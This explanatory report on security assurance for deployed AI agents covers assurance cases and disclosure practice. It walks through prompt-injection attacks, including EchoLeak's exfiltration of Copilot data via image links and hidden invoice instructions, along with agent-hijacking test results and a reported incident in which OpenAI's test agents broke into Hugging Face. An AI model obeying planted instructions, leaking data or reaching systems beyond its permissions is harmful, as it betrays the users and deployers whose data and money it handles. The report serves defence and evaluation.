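# Security assurance for deployed AI systems: what developers and deployers must provide

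## What security assurance is and why regulation alone does not provide it

Security assurance is confidence, justified by evidence that others can check, that a system meets its security claims in the setting where people use it. Buyers of operating systems, smart cards and network equipment have wanted it for decades, because nobody can tell by looking at a product whether it will withstand an attack. A bank that lets a model answer its customers has the same difficulty, and so does an office that lets one handle its mail.

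Assurance is different from security controls and from compliance, though people often confuse them. A control is a protection, such as a password check, a limit on payments, or a filter that screens incoming mail for hidden instructions. Compliance means meeting a rule, which may come from a statute, a contract or a standard. If a regulation obliges a company to run a mail filter, the company complies once it has installed one, but that doesn't show whether the filter stops a determined attacker. There is little reason for confidence until somebody has attacked the filter, written down how, and shown the results to a person who can check them. A system may also be quite secure yet come with no assurance, because its builders did good work but nobody tested it.

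The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates control from confidence in much the same way. Its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) considers both the functionality of controls, meaning how strong the mechanisms are, and their assurance, which it defines as "the measure of confidence" in the security they provide.

The distinction grew out of product evaluation for government buyers. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. Evaluators graded computer systems from D, for minimal protection, up to A1, for a design whose makers had formally verified it. A higher grade required both more protections and more evidence that they worked. European governments separated the two requirements in their own criteria in 1991. The Common Criteria, which merged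 the North American and European schemes later in the decade and became an international standard, kept them separate. Under the Common Criteria, a vendor writes down what its product protects, against whom and on what assumptions. A licensed laboratory then examines the product at one of seven levels of depth. The level measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, not how much protection the vendor claimed. The certificate also covers only one version in one configuration, which suits AI products poorly because their makers may replace the underlying model several times a year.

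### Who can see and change what

A deployed AI system usually involves several organisations. The model developer trains the model. It can see the training data, the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) and its own test results, and can retrain the model or withdraw a version. It normally knows little about the mailbox or bank account that somebody later connects to the model. The application builder writes the software around the model, including the standing instructions, filters and connections to email or payments. It decides which tools the model can call, but often rents the model through an interface and so cannot inspect the weights. Both companies count as developers in the broad sense, since each builds a model or an AI system.

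The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use under its own authority. It sets the permissions, decides which actions need a person's approval, and holds the logs of real use. It seldom sees the builder's code and almost never sees the training data. The user sees requests and answers, and may be able to approve or refuse an action.

One company may fill several of these roles, and there can be others. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* adds inference providers, the services that host and run models, and proposes that governments require developers, inference providers, deployers and users each to "secure the systems they control". That principle leaves gaps where the systems meet. An attack on an office agent may enter through the deployer's mail, work because of a weakness in the developer's model, and do damage through a connection that the builder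 wrote. Each party could truthfully report that its own part behaved as designed. It is also unsettled in practice who is responsible for what. A NIST workshop in May 2026 drew more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work.

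### The main attacks

The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directed federal agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence", but some still write "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) points out that elsewhere the word usually refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Existing legal definitions have not changed for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?* An "SI system" in a recent US document is therefore an ordinary AI system, not a superhuman one.

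NIST also maintains a widely used catalogue of attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life at which the attacker strikes, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. A new draft (NIST, 2026), open for comment until 18 December, concentrates on AI agents, which can take actions through tools such as email or payments as well as answer questions. The draft includes a separate index of attacks on agents.

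Four kinds of attack matter most for what follows.

- Prompt injection places instructions in what a model reads. A job applicant might hide white text in a CV telling the screening model to rank it first. The injection is indirect when, as here, the instructions sit in a document, an email or a web page that the model processes for somebody else.
- Data poisoning is tampering with the data that a model learns from or retrieves. Someone who edits a public help page could cause a support chatbot that draws on it to give out a fraudster's telephone number.
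- Evasion means altering an input so that a trained system misreads it. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that image classifiers took for speed limit signs.
- Theft can target the model or its data. A competitor may send a model many thousands of questions and train a copy on the answers; another attacker may coax it into repeating a private record from its training data.

Indirect prompt injection is the most troublesome of these for an agent, because the agent's job is to read what strangers send. Vassilev and colleagues list it under three kinds of harm, which are loss of availability, integrity and privacy. In an office, that could mean an agent that stalls, pays the wrong account, or forwards confidential letters.

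### An assurance case for an invoice agent

An assurance case is a structured document that links a claim about a system to the argument and the evidence for it. Engineers developed the form for safety in industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil before security specialists adopted it. A small example shows how an assurance case works and who has to contribute to it.

Suppose a wholesaler buys an AI agent from a software firm, which rents the model from a developer. The agent reads the wholesaler's accounts inbox, compares each invoice with the purchase orders, and pays. Such uses are common. Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, many for finance and business operations. An attacker emails the wholesaler an invoice whose PDF contains text too small for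 a person to notice. The text says that the supplier has changed banks and that payment is due today.

The claim has to name an attacker, a route and a limit, or nobody could test it. The wholesaler claims that an outsider who can send email to the accounts inbox cannot make the company lose more than €2,000 in a day by deceiving the agent. A claim that "the agent is secure" would be untestable because it names none of the three.

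| Step in the argument | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent can move money only by sending a request to the payment service | List of the agent's tools and credentials; a test in which someone with those credentials tries every other route to the bank | Application builder for the design; deployer for the live permissions |
| 2. The payment service pays only accounts on an approved list, which finance staff maintain and the agent cannot edit | Review of the service's code; log of refused test payments; record of who can edit the list | Application builder for the code; deployer for the list |
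| 3. The service pays at most €2,000 a day in total without a person's approval, and the approver sees the original invoice and account number | The limit as configured; a test that tries to get round it by splitting payments; a trial with fake requests among real ones | Deployer for the limit and the trial; application builder for the splitting test |
| 4. The agent seldom follows instructions hidden in an invoice | Attack success rate, here the share of attacked invoices after which the agent requests the payment the attacker wanted | Model developer for the model alone; application builder for the whole product |
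| 5. Staff notice a wrong payment by the next morning, and the tests stay current | Logs that the agent cannot alter; daily reconciliation records; notices of model and software changes, with repeated tests | Deployer for logs and records; both developers for the notices |

The claim depends on the first three steps. If money can leave only through the payment service and only to known accounts, and payments above €2,000 need a person's approval, the limit holds even if every hidden instruction works. The payment service therefore has to be ordinary software outside the model. It compares an account number with a list, and no wording in an email changes the result. If the approval screen displayed the agent's own summary, an attacker who had deceived the agent could deceive the approver as well.

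Step 4 affects how often the company comes near its limit. The figure is only as reliable as the testers' effort, so they should use adaptive attacks, which they design or adjust with knowledge of the defence. Step 5 keeps a €2,000 loss in one day from recurring every day for a month.

Very little in this design is specific to AI. *AI security experts call for stronger deployment controls* (Tarre, 2026) quotes Tim Hudson, president of the OpenSSL Corporation, who lists the controls he thinks fix failures at the point where a system acts: identity, least privilege (giving a program only the access its task needs), restrictions on outgoing traffic, admission control, velocity limits, and logs that people can verify afterwards. The wholesaler's approved list, daily cap and logs are examples. These controls provide assurance only when combined with the items in the right-hand columns of the table.

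The case also shows how confidence can stop being justified without an attack. If the builder ships an update that lets the agent correct supplier records, step 2 no longer holds, even though the model and the daily cap are unchanged. If the developer replaces the model, the rate in step 4 describes a model no longer in use. A manager may also raise the cap at the end of the quarter to clear a backlog. A different party controls each of these changes, and the others may never hear of it.

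The case has two limits. First, the wholesaler chose the sum of €2,000 itself, and an insurer might well find it too high. No standard could have supplied the figure; Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any tolerable level of risk because it depends too much on context. Second, the claim covers only money. If an injected instruction made the agent forward the company's correspondence to a stranger, all five steps would still hold, so confidentiality needs its own claim and evidence, starting with which addresses the agent can write to.

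### What regulation leaves open

A legislature could require the wholesaler and its suppliers to secure the agent. Such duties usually specify an outcome, such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" security. This is sensible, because a statute that named particular filters would soon be out of date. But only evidence about this system in this company can show whether a €2,000 cap is low enough, or whether the payment service adds up split payments correctly. A more specific rule can miss the weak point. Hudson gives the example of a rule about who may possess a model's weights, which he thinks would fix none of the defects on his list.

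*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI to show that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Gödel showed in 1931 that a finite set of rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement, and that adding an unprovable truth as a new rule still leaves others that cannot be proved. The paper treats guardrails, the constraints that should make an AI system refuse or block bad behaviour, as a finite set of rules with the same limitation.

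The theorem proves that successful attack prompts exist, but it does not show how to find one or how much the search would cost. It also allows narrow guarantees. A finite set of rules can still prove many things, such as that a payment service rejects every account number missing from its list. But the theorem rules out a guarantee that a system will withstand every prompt, so a regulator cannot write the right guardrails once and certify systems against them permanently. When NIST announced the result in June 2026, it concluded that security has to be continuous, with testers who look for new attacks before adversaries find them, regular updates, and preparation to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. Vassilev describes the aim as making a new exploit cost more to find than attackers can spend.

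Assurance evidence also ages. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported in July that the hacking skills of new models were outgrowing the existing tests for them. An assurance case with no date and no list of the changes that would void it is little better than an old certificate. But a deployer can revise an assurance case in an afternoon, while a law takes years to amend. Legal dates can also slip after lawmakers have agreed on them, as the European Union's delays to parts of its AI Act illustrate.

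Regulators also rarely see inside the systems. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report after the AI break-ins of summer 2026. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that European law made that incident reportable but may not cover future ones. Even when the law requires a report, a company can report only what it has noticed. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites reporting by Reuters that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

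Legal duties are still needed because the firm that could prevent a loss does not always bear it. If a stranger drains the wholesaler's account, the wholesaler pays, so it has every reason to build the payment service well. If the stranger instead uses the agent to send convincing fraudulent letters to 300 suppliers, most of the loss falls on them. A firm that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on preventing the second kind of loss. The summer's victims were also outsiders. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, point out that the harm came from research and testing, before any third party had access to the models, so no customer was in a position to ask for better security. They want legal rules for the development process itself. Porcaro would rather use tort law, the law of compensation for harm, and treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous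 activity. In American law, whoever carries on such an activity is strictly liable, which means they pay for the damage even if they took reasonable care.

Messieh (2024), in *Design questions in the software liability debate*, traces decades of argument over whether vendors should be legally liable for insecure software. According to Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, existing laws already shape enforcement and liability for AI security incidents. How the law will change is less certain. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* opposes a proposal by some US senators to limit both the liability of large technology firms and the power of states to act against them. OpenAI, meanwhile, asks for legal security requirements. Its request is partly self-interested, since the duties would also bind its competitors and would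 place part of the burden on deployers and users, but it shows that support for such requirements extends beyond the industry's critics.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, raises a different objection, that much of the problem is not new. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), published in November, argues that long-standing security practice would probably have prevented the recent breaches, and that developers discovered most of them so late because of poor monitoring. Two months earlier, *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) said that stronger sandboxing (running a program in isolation) and monitoring could have prevented or softened the Hugging Face incident, and urged lawmakers to limit new legislation to gaps in existing law. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) likewise attributes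 the events to faulty test environments that years-old standards could have prevented, though Thallam thinks Congress could plausibly set up a system of incident reporting.

This account of the summer's failures is persuasive, but it applies less completely to deployed agents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agrees that conventional practice is foundational, but its *Issue Brief* adds that it must be combined with practices designed for the particular risks of frontier AI. The invoice agent suggests roughly where conventional practice stops being enough. A bank's security staff would have recognized restricted credentials, an approved list, a daily cap and protected logs twenty years ago. Step 4 would have been new to them, because no traditional method measures how often a language model will follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in an invoice.

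The EFF's point also strengthens the argument for assurance more than it weakens it. If some of the world's largest technology companies did not follow well-known practices, then knowing the right practices was not enough. Customers and neighbours had no evidence to distinguish a working sandbox from one that existed only on paper. A law can compel a company to produce such evidence and penalise it if the evidence is false. But the evidence has to come from the organisations that built and run the system, or from evaluators whom those organisations let in and often pay.

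## Two flaws found by outsiders: EchoLeak in Microsoft Copilot and the entry into Anthropic's systems

Some evidence about a deployed system comes from people whom neither its developer nor its deployer hired. Security researchers look for flaws in other companies' products, for money, reputation or enjoyment, and they sometimes disprove what a company believed about its own defences. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, leak a company's confidential data. Microsoft thanked Aim for the report. In October 2026 the startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into the business systems of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the rules.

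### How EchoLeak worked

Copilot works inside Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the flaw. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the emails and files the employee can open and copies relevant passages into the model's prompt. The model then uses these passages to write its answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A stranger's email can therefore end up in the same prompt as a confidential plan, and the model cannot reliably determine which text to follow as instructions.

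Aim named its attack EchoLeak, and the public register of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions worded like ordinary business correspondence. When the employee later asks Copilot about a project, its search retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model follows the instructions, picks out the most sensitive details in its prompt and writes them into the web address of an image in its answer. When the chat window tries to load the image, it sends those details to the attacker's server.

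Aim called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee never has to open the email or click a link. However, the employee does have to ask Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email, and the attacker gets only what that employee could have opened.

Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and each failed for a different reason.

| Safeguard | Why it failed | A test that could have exposed the weakness |
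|---|---|---|
| A classifier that screens incoming text for injected instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient | Attack emails from testers who know what the classifier looks for |
| A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers | It covered the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common one | Every permitted way of writing a link or image, run through the filter |
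| A browser rule that loads images only from approved domains | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch material from any outside address on request | A search of every approved domain for services that do this |
| The employee's own judgement | The instructions kept Copilot from naming the email as a source, so the result looked like a broken image | A comparison of the sources Copilot retrieved with the sources it displayed |

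Only the classifier deals with a problem specific to language models. The link filter and the browser rule are web security measures. Reddy and Gujral classify the misuse of the Teams service as server-side request forgery, which had its own entry in a standard 2021 list of common web flaws, so an experienced web tester would have known to look for it. Reddy and Gujral relied on public accounts, mainly Aim's, and did not reproduce the attack. Microsoft's filters are proprietary, so some of their explanation of why the filters failed is inference.

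Testing each safeguard separately might still have missed the whole chain. The invoice agent's assurance case left confidentiality to a separate claim. For Copilot, that claim could have been that an outsider who can send email to an employee cannot make anything the employee can read reach a server outside the company. To test it, Microsoft could have planted a distinctive string in a trial mailbox, let skilled attackers send any emails they liked, and monitored all outgoing traffic for the string. If the string turned up outside the company, the claim was false, whichever safeguard had let it through.

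Microsoft had reason to run such a test by the summer of 2024. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher reported to Microsoft in February of that year. A phishing email made Copilot collect sensitive information from the user's inbox and hide it inside a link, and the data left only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July, six months before Aim reported one that needed no click. Amazon had a similar problem with its business assistant, Amazon Q, and stopped displaying links. This is somewhat less convenient for users but leaves no link filter to evade.

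Given this history, EchoLeak was also less new than its reputation suggests. Simon Willison, a programmer who has followed prompt injection closely, called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, although Reddy and Gujral write that people largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak. All of these attacks needed a system that could access private data, read an attacker's text, and send data out. EchoLeak was new mainly because it did not need the user to click anything, which removed the last point at which a careful employee could have stopped the attack.

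### What Microsoft could fix and what customers could limit

Only Microsoft could repair the classifier, the link filter, the list of approved domains and the Teams service. It finished the fix in May 2025, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports Microsoft's statement that customers did not need to do anything. Hosted services have an advantage here over software that each company installs itself, because the vendor can protect every customer with one repair, though customers cannot easily check it.

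Customers also had little means of checking for damage. Microsoft said it knew of no attack on a customer, but stolen data would have left through a Microsoft address, and a company's own network monitoring would probably have treated that traffic as normal. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. If a user had connected the agent to Gmail, hidden text in an email could make it send inbox data to an attacker's website. Because the request came from the service's side, it might never appear in the records of the user's browser or company.

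Microsoft gave EchoLeak a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. These scores measure how bad an attack could be, not whether a deployer lost anything. To find that out, the deployer has to ask the developer which logs it searched, over what period and for what pattern.

Customers did control how much an attack could reach. An email to any employee may be enough to expose the board's papers if everyone can open them, but an attacker has to find one of the right six people if access is limited to six. A company could also have given Copilot only to staff who needed it. Keeping outside email away from Copilot would have blocked this attack, but it's less clear that customers had a practical way to do that. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* blames the exposure on the product's default settings, and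 according to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external messages. Turning on such an option makes Copilot less useful, since it can no longer summarise a supplier's complaint.

Reddy and Gujral propose making internal sources the default and letting Copilot read outside mail only when the user asks for it. They also match eight defences against the steps of the attack in a table. According to the table, labelling outside text as untrusted would not by itself stop the final leak, but strictly limiting which addresses the chat window can contact would. This fits what happened, but the table is based on reasoning, not measurement. Reddy and Gujral once describe its entries as results of "our tests", but they say in their limitations section that they ran no experiments.

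### The entry into Anthropic's systems

Cathedral looked for a way into a developer, Anthropic, rather than a product. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's short-lived cost-cutting office, founded the startup in 2026. Its findings became public on 26 October, when the *Washington Post* reported on a draft of its report. According to *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), Cathedral claimed that flaws in business software from outside suppliers had given its agents a way to Anthropic's sensitive information, and that they had found it in under 12 hours.

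The agents came in through tools for administration, sales, human resources and IT, and didn't have to defeat Claude. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, calls these tools the kind of software every company runs in the background. According to Cathedral's draft, the agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and workplace chat messages on Slack, including some about Anthropic's advanced models. The draft describes the result as a wake-up call for every company in America.

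Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It said these held business contact details for customers and partners and some basic user account records, and that the researchers had not reached users' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights. According to press reports, Cathedral's draft doesn't list any of those either, so the two sides largely agree about what was exposed. The exposure still went beyond routine business records, because chat messages about unreleased models can contain research secrets even when no code is attached.

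Accounts differ on whether the hack took twelve hours or several days. Wright (2026) reports in *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* that Logan Graham, who leads cybersecurity at Anthropic, answered that it had really taken "several days". The two figures may measure different things. By Anthropic's account, the researchers first spent several days attacking its own software without success and then turned to the outside tools. The agents that got in could have run for twelve hours, while the whole campaign lasted several days. The failed days also matter to a company estimating its own risk, since they are some evidence that the software Anthropic wrote itself was harder to break.

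Anthropic also said that its monitoring had detected part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had cut off access the same day, and that it had no evidence of anyone else using the flaws, according to Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026). This account leaves unclear how much of the activity the monitoring missed. The company informed federal officials and switched off the affected software until its vendors confirmed they had fixed it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026).

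The companies disagree more sharply about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic said that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, had not fully followed the rules of its bug-bounty programme, and had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum, in line with good research practice. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the agents' logs and Anthropic's own, and neither company has published them.

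Cathedral and Anthropic both had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security, and one of its founders, Gavin Kliger, was reportedly involved in an earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market debut that would value it at about $2 trillion, a figure from *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026). The closest to a neutral opinion comes from Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI coding company Cognition, who read Cathedral's draft at the newspaper's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thought that the researchers had found a significant problem, that connecting outside applications to company systems is a risk for everyone, and that Anthropic could have managed its vendors better. He was judging from Cathedral's document, but his criticism doesn't depend on which side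 is right about the 12 hours.

An assurance case for a Claude-based product could have missed this route even if every step about the model was sound. A deployer that relies on a developer to keep information confidential also depends on the developer's payroll and sales software, and should ask whether the developer's evidence covers that software.

### Disclosure, bounties and legal protection

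In coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately reports a flaw to the system's owner and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay. Aim followed this process with EchoLeak, contacting Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft completed the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and both published on 11 June. Many researchers set a deadline so that the owner can't delay indefinitely. Google's Project Zero normally allows 90 days, while Aim waited about five months.

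For most of those months, Copilot's customers were using a product with a serious open flaw that nobody had told them about. If Aim had published in January, cautious companies could have switched Copilot off, but attackers would have had the method before Microsoft had a fix. Waiting is the better choice only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. AI tools that search for flaws make it more likely that someone will, which is a reason for owners to accept shorter delays before disclosure.

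Cathedral, too, told Anthropic before the story appeared. EchoLeak got a public register entry and a technical account that other companies could learn from, but Chowdhary notes that nobody had named the vendors or the flaws behind the Anthropic intrusion. So another company using the same sales software could not tell from the coverage whether it had been exposed.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws. The money attracts researchers, but the terms matter just as much because they set out which systems a researcher may attack and how. This permission legally distinguishes a tester from an intruder. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, with no general exception for good intentions.

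Graham called Cathedral's approach "out of scope" because it relied on several vulnerabilities in third-party products. The limit is reasonable because Anthropic can't authorise attacks on software it doesn't own. But criminals ignore the limit, so a bounty programme that excludes outside software leaves one of the likelier routes of attack untested. A company can close that gap by writing test rights into its vendor contracts and hiring testers under an agreed scope. OpenAI did hire Cathedral. A week after the story broke, OpenAI announced that the startup would use OpenAI's models to challenge OpenAI's defences, and that it was more than quadrupling its rewards for critical findings.

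For researchers who work without a contract, the main protection is a safe harbour, a system owner's promise not to take legal action against anyone who follows its published rules. The US Department of Justice adopted a similar policy in 2022, directing federal prosecutors not to bring computer-fraud charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. AI researchers also usually need an account to test a model, and because the testing may break the terms of use, a developer can end their work by closing the account. Shayne Longpre and colleagues therefore argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers should promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts.

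A safe-harbour promise would be hard to apply in Cathedral's case, because any sensible one would require a researcher to take no more data than necessary and to report everything, and both points are in dispute. Requiring testers to keep a complete, tamper-resistant log and submit it with their report would help settle such disputes. This should be easier for agents than for people, since software can record every command an agent runs.

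### A standard report for AI flaws

Private disclosure works best when a flaw has one owner, but flaws in AI systems often have several. Matthews reports that researchers at the firm Alt Security found dozens of vulnerabilities in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI assistants with other computer systems. In controlled experiments, the researchers bypassed security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. They did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems. By late November 2026, developers had released fixes for the five vulnerabilities that Alt Security had named publicly, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have sped up the five fixes, or Alt Security may have kept the other vulnerabilities private because no fix existed.

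Longpre and colleagues proposed a system for such cases in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Its more than 30 authors include specialists in software security, machine learning and law. They use "flaw" to cover unsafe or discriminatory behaviour as well as security holes, and observe that AI developers have much weaker channels for reporting flaws than software companies do. Researchers may tell only one developer about an attack that works on several, post it on social media, or keep quiet for fear of losing their accounts.

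Under the proposal, a researcher would fill in a standard report giving the system and its version, the behaviour, the steps that reproduce it and the policy it violates. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of a wide range of flaws, publish rules of engagement for researchers, and offer a safe harbour to those who follow them. A shared coordination centre would then pass each report to every developer and other party that the flaw might affect, which is the newer and harder part of the proposal. Some of the rest is becoming expected practice, and the European standard ETSI EN 304 223 requires a vulnerability disclosure process.

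Suppose a researcher discovers a form of hidden text that makes one model change the payee on an invoice. If she tells only that model's developer, rival developers won't know to test for it, and neither the wholesaler nor the firm that built its invoice agent will learn that their measured attack success rate is out of date. A coordination centre could send the full report to the model developers and the agent's builder. The wholesaler needs only a notice that the earlier test result no longer holds, so that it can lower the daily payment cap until the builder has tested again.

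Shared reports might not have prevented ShadowLeak, which a researcher reported to OpenAI in June 2025, the same month that EchoLeak became public. EchoLeak's data left through an image in the answer and ShadowLeak's through the agent's own browsing, so a report of the exact steps in Copilot would not have matched ShadowLeak. A report of the general pattern would have, but Willison and others had been describing that pattern in public for some time. Sharing reports would mainly have given each developer a specific, dated report to answer, instead of a blog post that it was free to ignore.

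Critics of such schemes worry about the volume of reports. AI tools can write plausible reports faster than engineers can read them, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless submissions. Supporters answer that standard reports are quicker to sort, compare and merge. This helps with honest duplicates but less with invented flaws, because a language model can also fill in a form. A better filter would run the submitted steps automatically against the named version and send an engineer only the reports whose steps succeed. Since a model's answers vary, reporters would also have to state how often the attack works, and the coordination centre would need enough test accounts to check.

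Another objection is that a safe harbour gives attackers cover, since an intruder who is caught can claim to have been doing research. However, the proposal would protect only people who follow the rules of engagement, and anyone who sold the data or demanded a ransom would have broken them. An intruder who never filed a report would also find the claim hard to support. The difficult cases involve real researchers with a commercial interest who go further than the rules allow. Developers could deal with some of these by making the protection depend on a full log, and courts would have to deal with the rest.

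Passing reports to more people also makes leaks more likely, and a central store of unrepaired flaws would be a valuable target for any intelligence service. In October 2026 researchers found serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70 per cent of websites. News of the flaws leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), and governments and other organisations took sites offline while they installed the fixes. A coordination centre can lower this risk, but not remove it, by sending the working attack only to those who have to reproduce it and a plain warning to everyone else. There is little reason to distribute a report widely before the fix if a single company can repair the flaw, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak.

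Some flaws have no complete patch, so a deadline that assumes a coming repair makes little sense for them. Vassilev's theorem implies that attack prompts will remain however many guardrails a developer adds, and nobody can recall an open-weight model from the people who have already downloaded it. Reporting such a flaw can still be useful, because the model is only one part of the system. Reddy and Gujral credit Microsoft's changes to Copilot with stripping certain links and images out of incoming text, which blocks one route of attack without making the model immune to hidden instructions. For these flaws, the deadline should run until deployers have a workable way to limit the damage. The published notice should describe that measure and list the product versions it protects.

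## Attack tests and designed limits for AI agents

One step in the assurance case for the wholesaler's invoice agent relied on an attack success rate, which measures how often hidden instructions work. Developers now publish similar rates with their major models. A low rate may mean that the model resists attack or only that the attackers were weak, and experiments from 2025 showed that a buyer could easily confuse the two.

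### The same model at 11 and 81 per cent

In January 2025, the US government's AI testing unit, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an experiment on "agent hijacking", its name for indirect prompt injection against an agent. The experiment used AgentDojo, an open-source set of tests from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat and a bank. In each trial, the agent receives a legitimate task from its user and then comes across data containing instructions for a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that best resisted AgentDojo's stock attacks.

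The strongest stock attack succeeded in 11 per cent of trials. CAISI then worked with red teamers, testers who play the attacker, from the UK AI Security Institute to write new attacks for this particular model, using a random part of the workspace tasks. The best one succeeded in 81 per cent of trials on workspace tasks they had kept aside, so the rise can't be explained by wording that happened to suit the tasks used to develop the attacks. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker may not need to know much about a victim's set-up.

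Both measurements used the same model. A buyer who had seen only the 11 per cent result would have had an accurate figure for an attacker who made no special effort.

CAISI also compared five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to copying and deleting the user's largest files and then sending a ransom note. The average success rate was 57 per cent, but rates varied widely between tasks. Attacks often got the agent to download and run a malicious script, which would have let the attacker do much else on the user's computer. Mass theft of files worked less often but would harm the victim far more than the email would. A deployer can therefore learn little about its likely losses from an average over such tasks.

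### A public competition and twelve broken defences

Any small team runs out of ideas for attacks, so the security company Gray Swan opened the testing to the public. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models, without knowing which model they were attacking. The 44 simulated deployments included a medical assistant with access to other patients' records and a shopping agent serving a 14-year-old who wanted a gun. Automated judges decided whether each claimed attack had succeeded, and experts from the British and American government institutes were available to hear appeals.

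*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports about 1.8 million attack attempts, of which more than 62,000, or 3.4 per cent, succeeded. The paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7 per cent because it divides successes by user sessions, and a session can contain several attempts. A vendor could truthfully advertise either figure as its attack success rate.

Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, against 5.7 per cent for attacks that the user typed into the chat. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised payment, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent respectively. Indirect injection is the relevant category for the invoice agent, which acts on documents from strangers.

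Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. After one attempt, models broke their rules on 20 to 60 per cent of the targeted behaviours. After ten attempts, most models had failed on nearly all of them. These rates don't show how often a newly written attack would succeed, because every attack in the set had already worked against at least one model. They do show that attacks often transferred between models. Attacks that beat the more robust models usually beat the weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. Larger or more capable models were not reliably safer.

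A later Gray Swan competition, with 13 models, more than 400 participants and over 250,000 attempts, had similar results. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, participants hijacked every model at least once, but the models differed sharply in how often they were hijacked. That difference is useful to a buyer.

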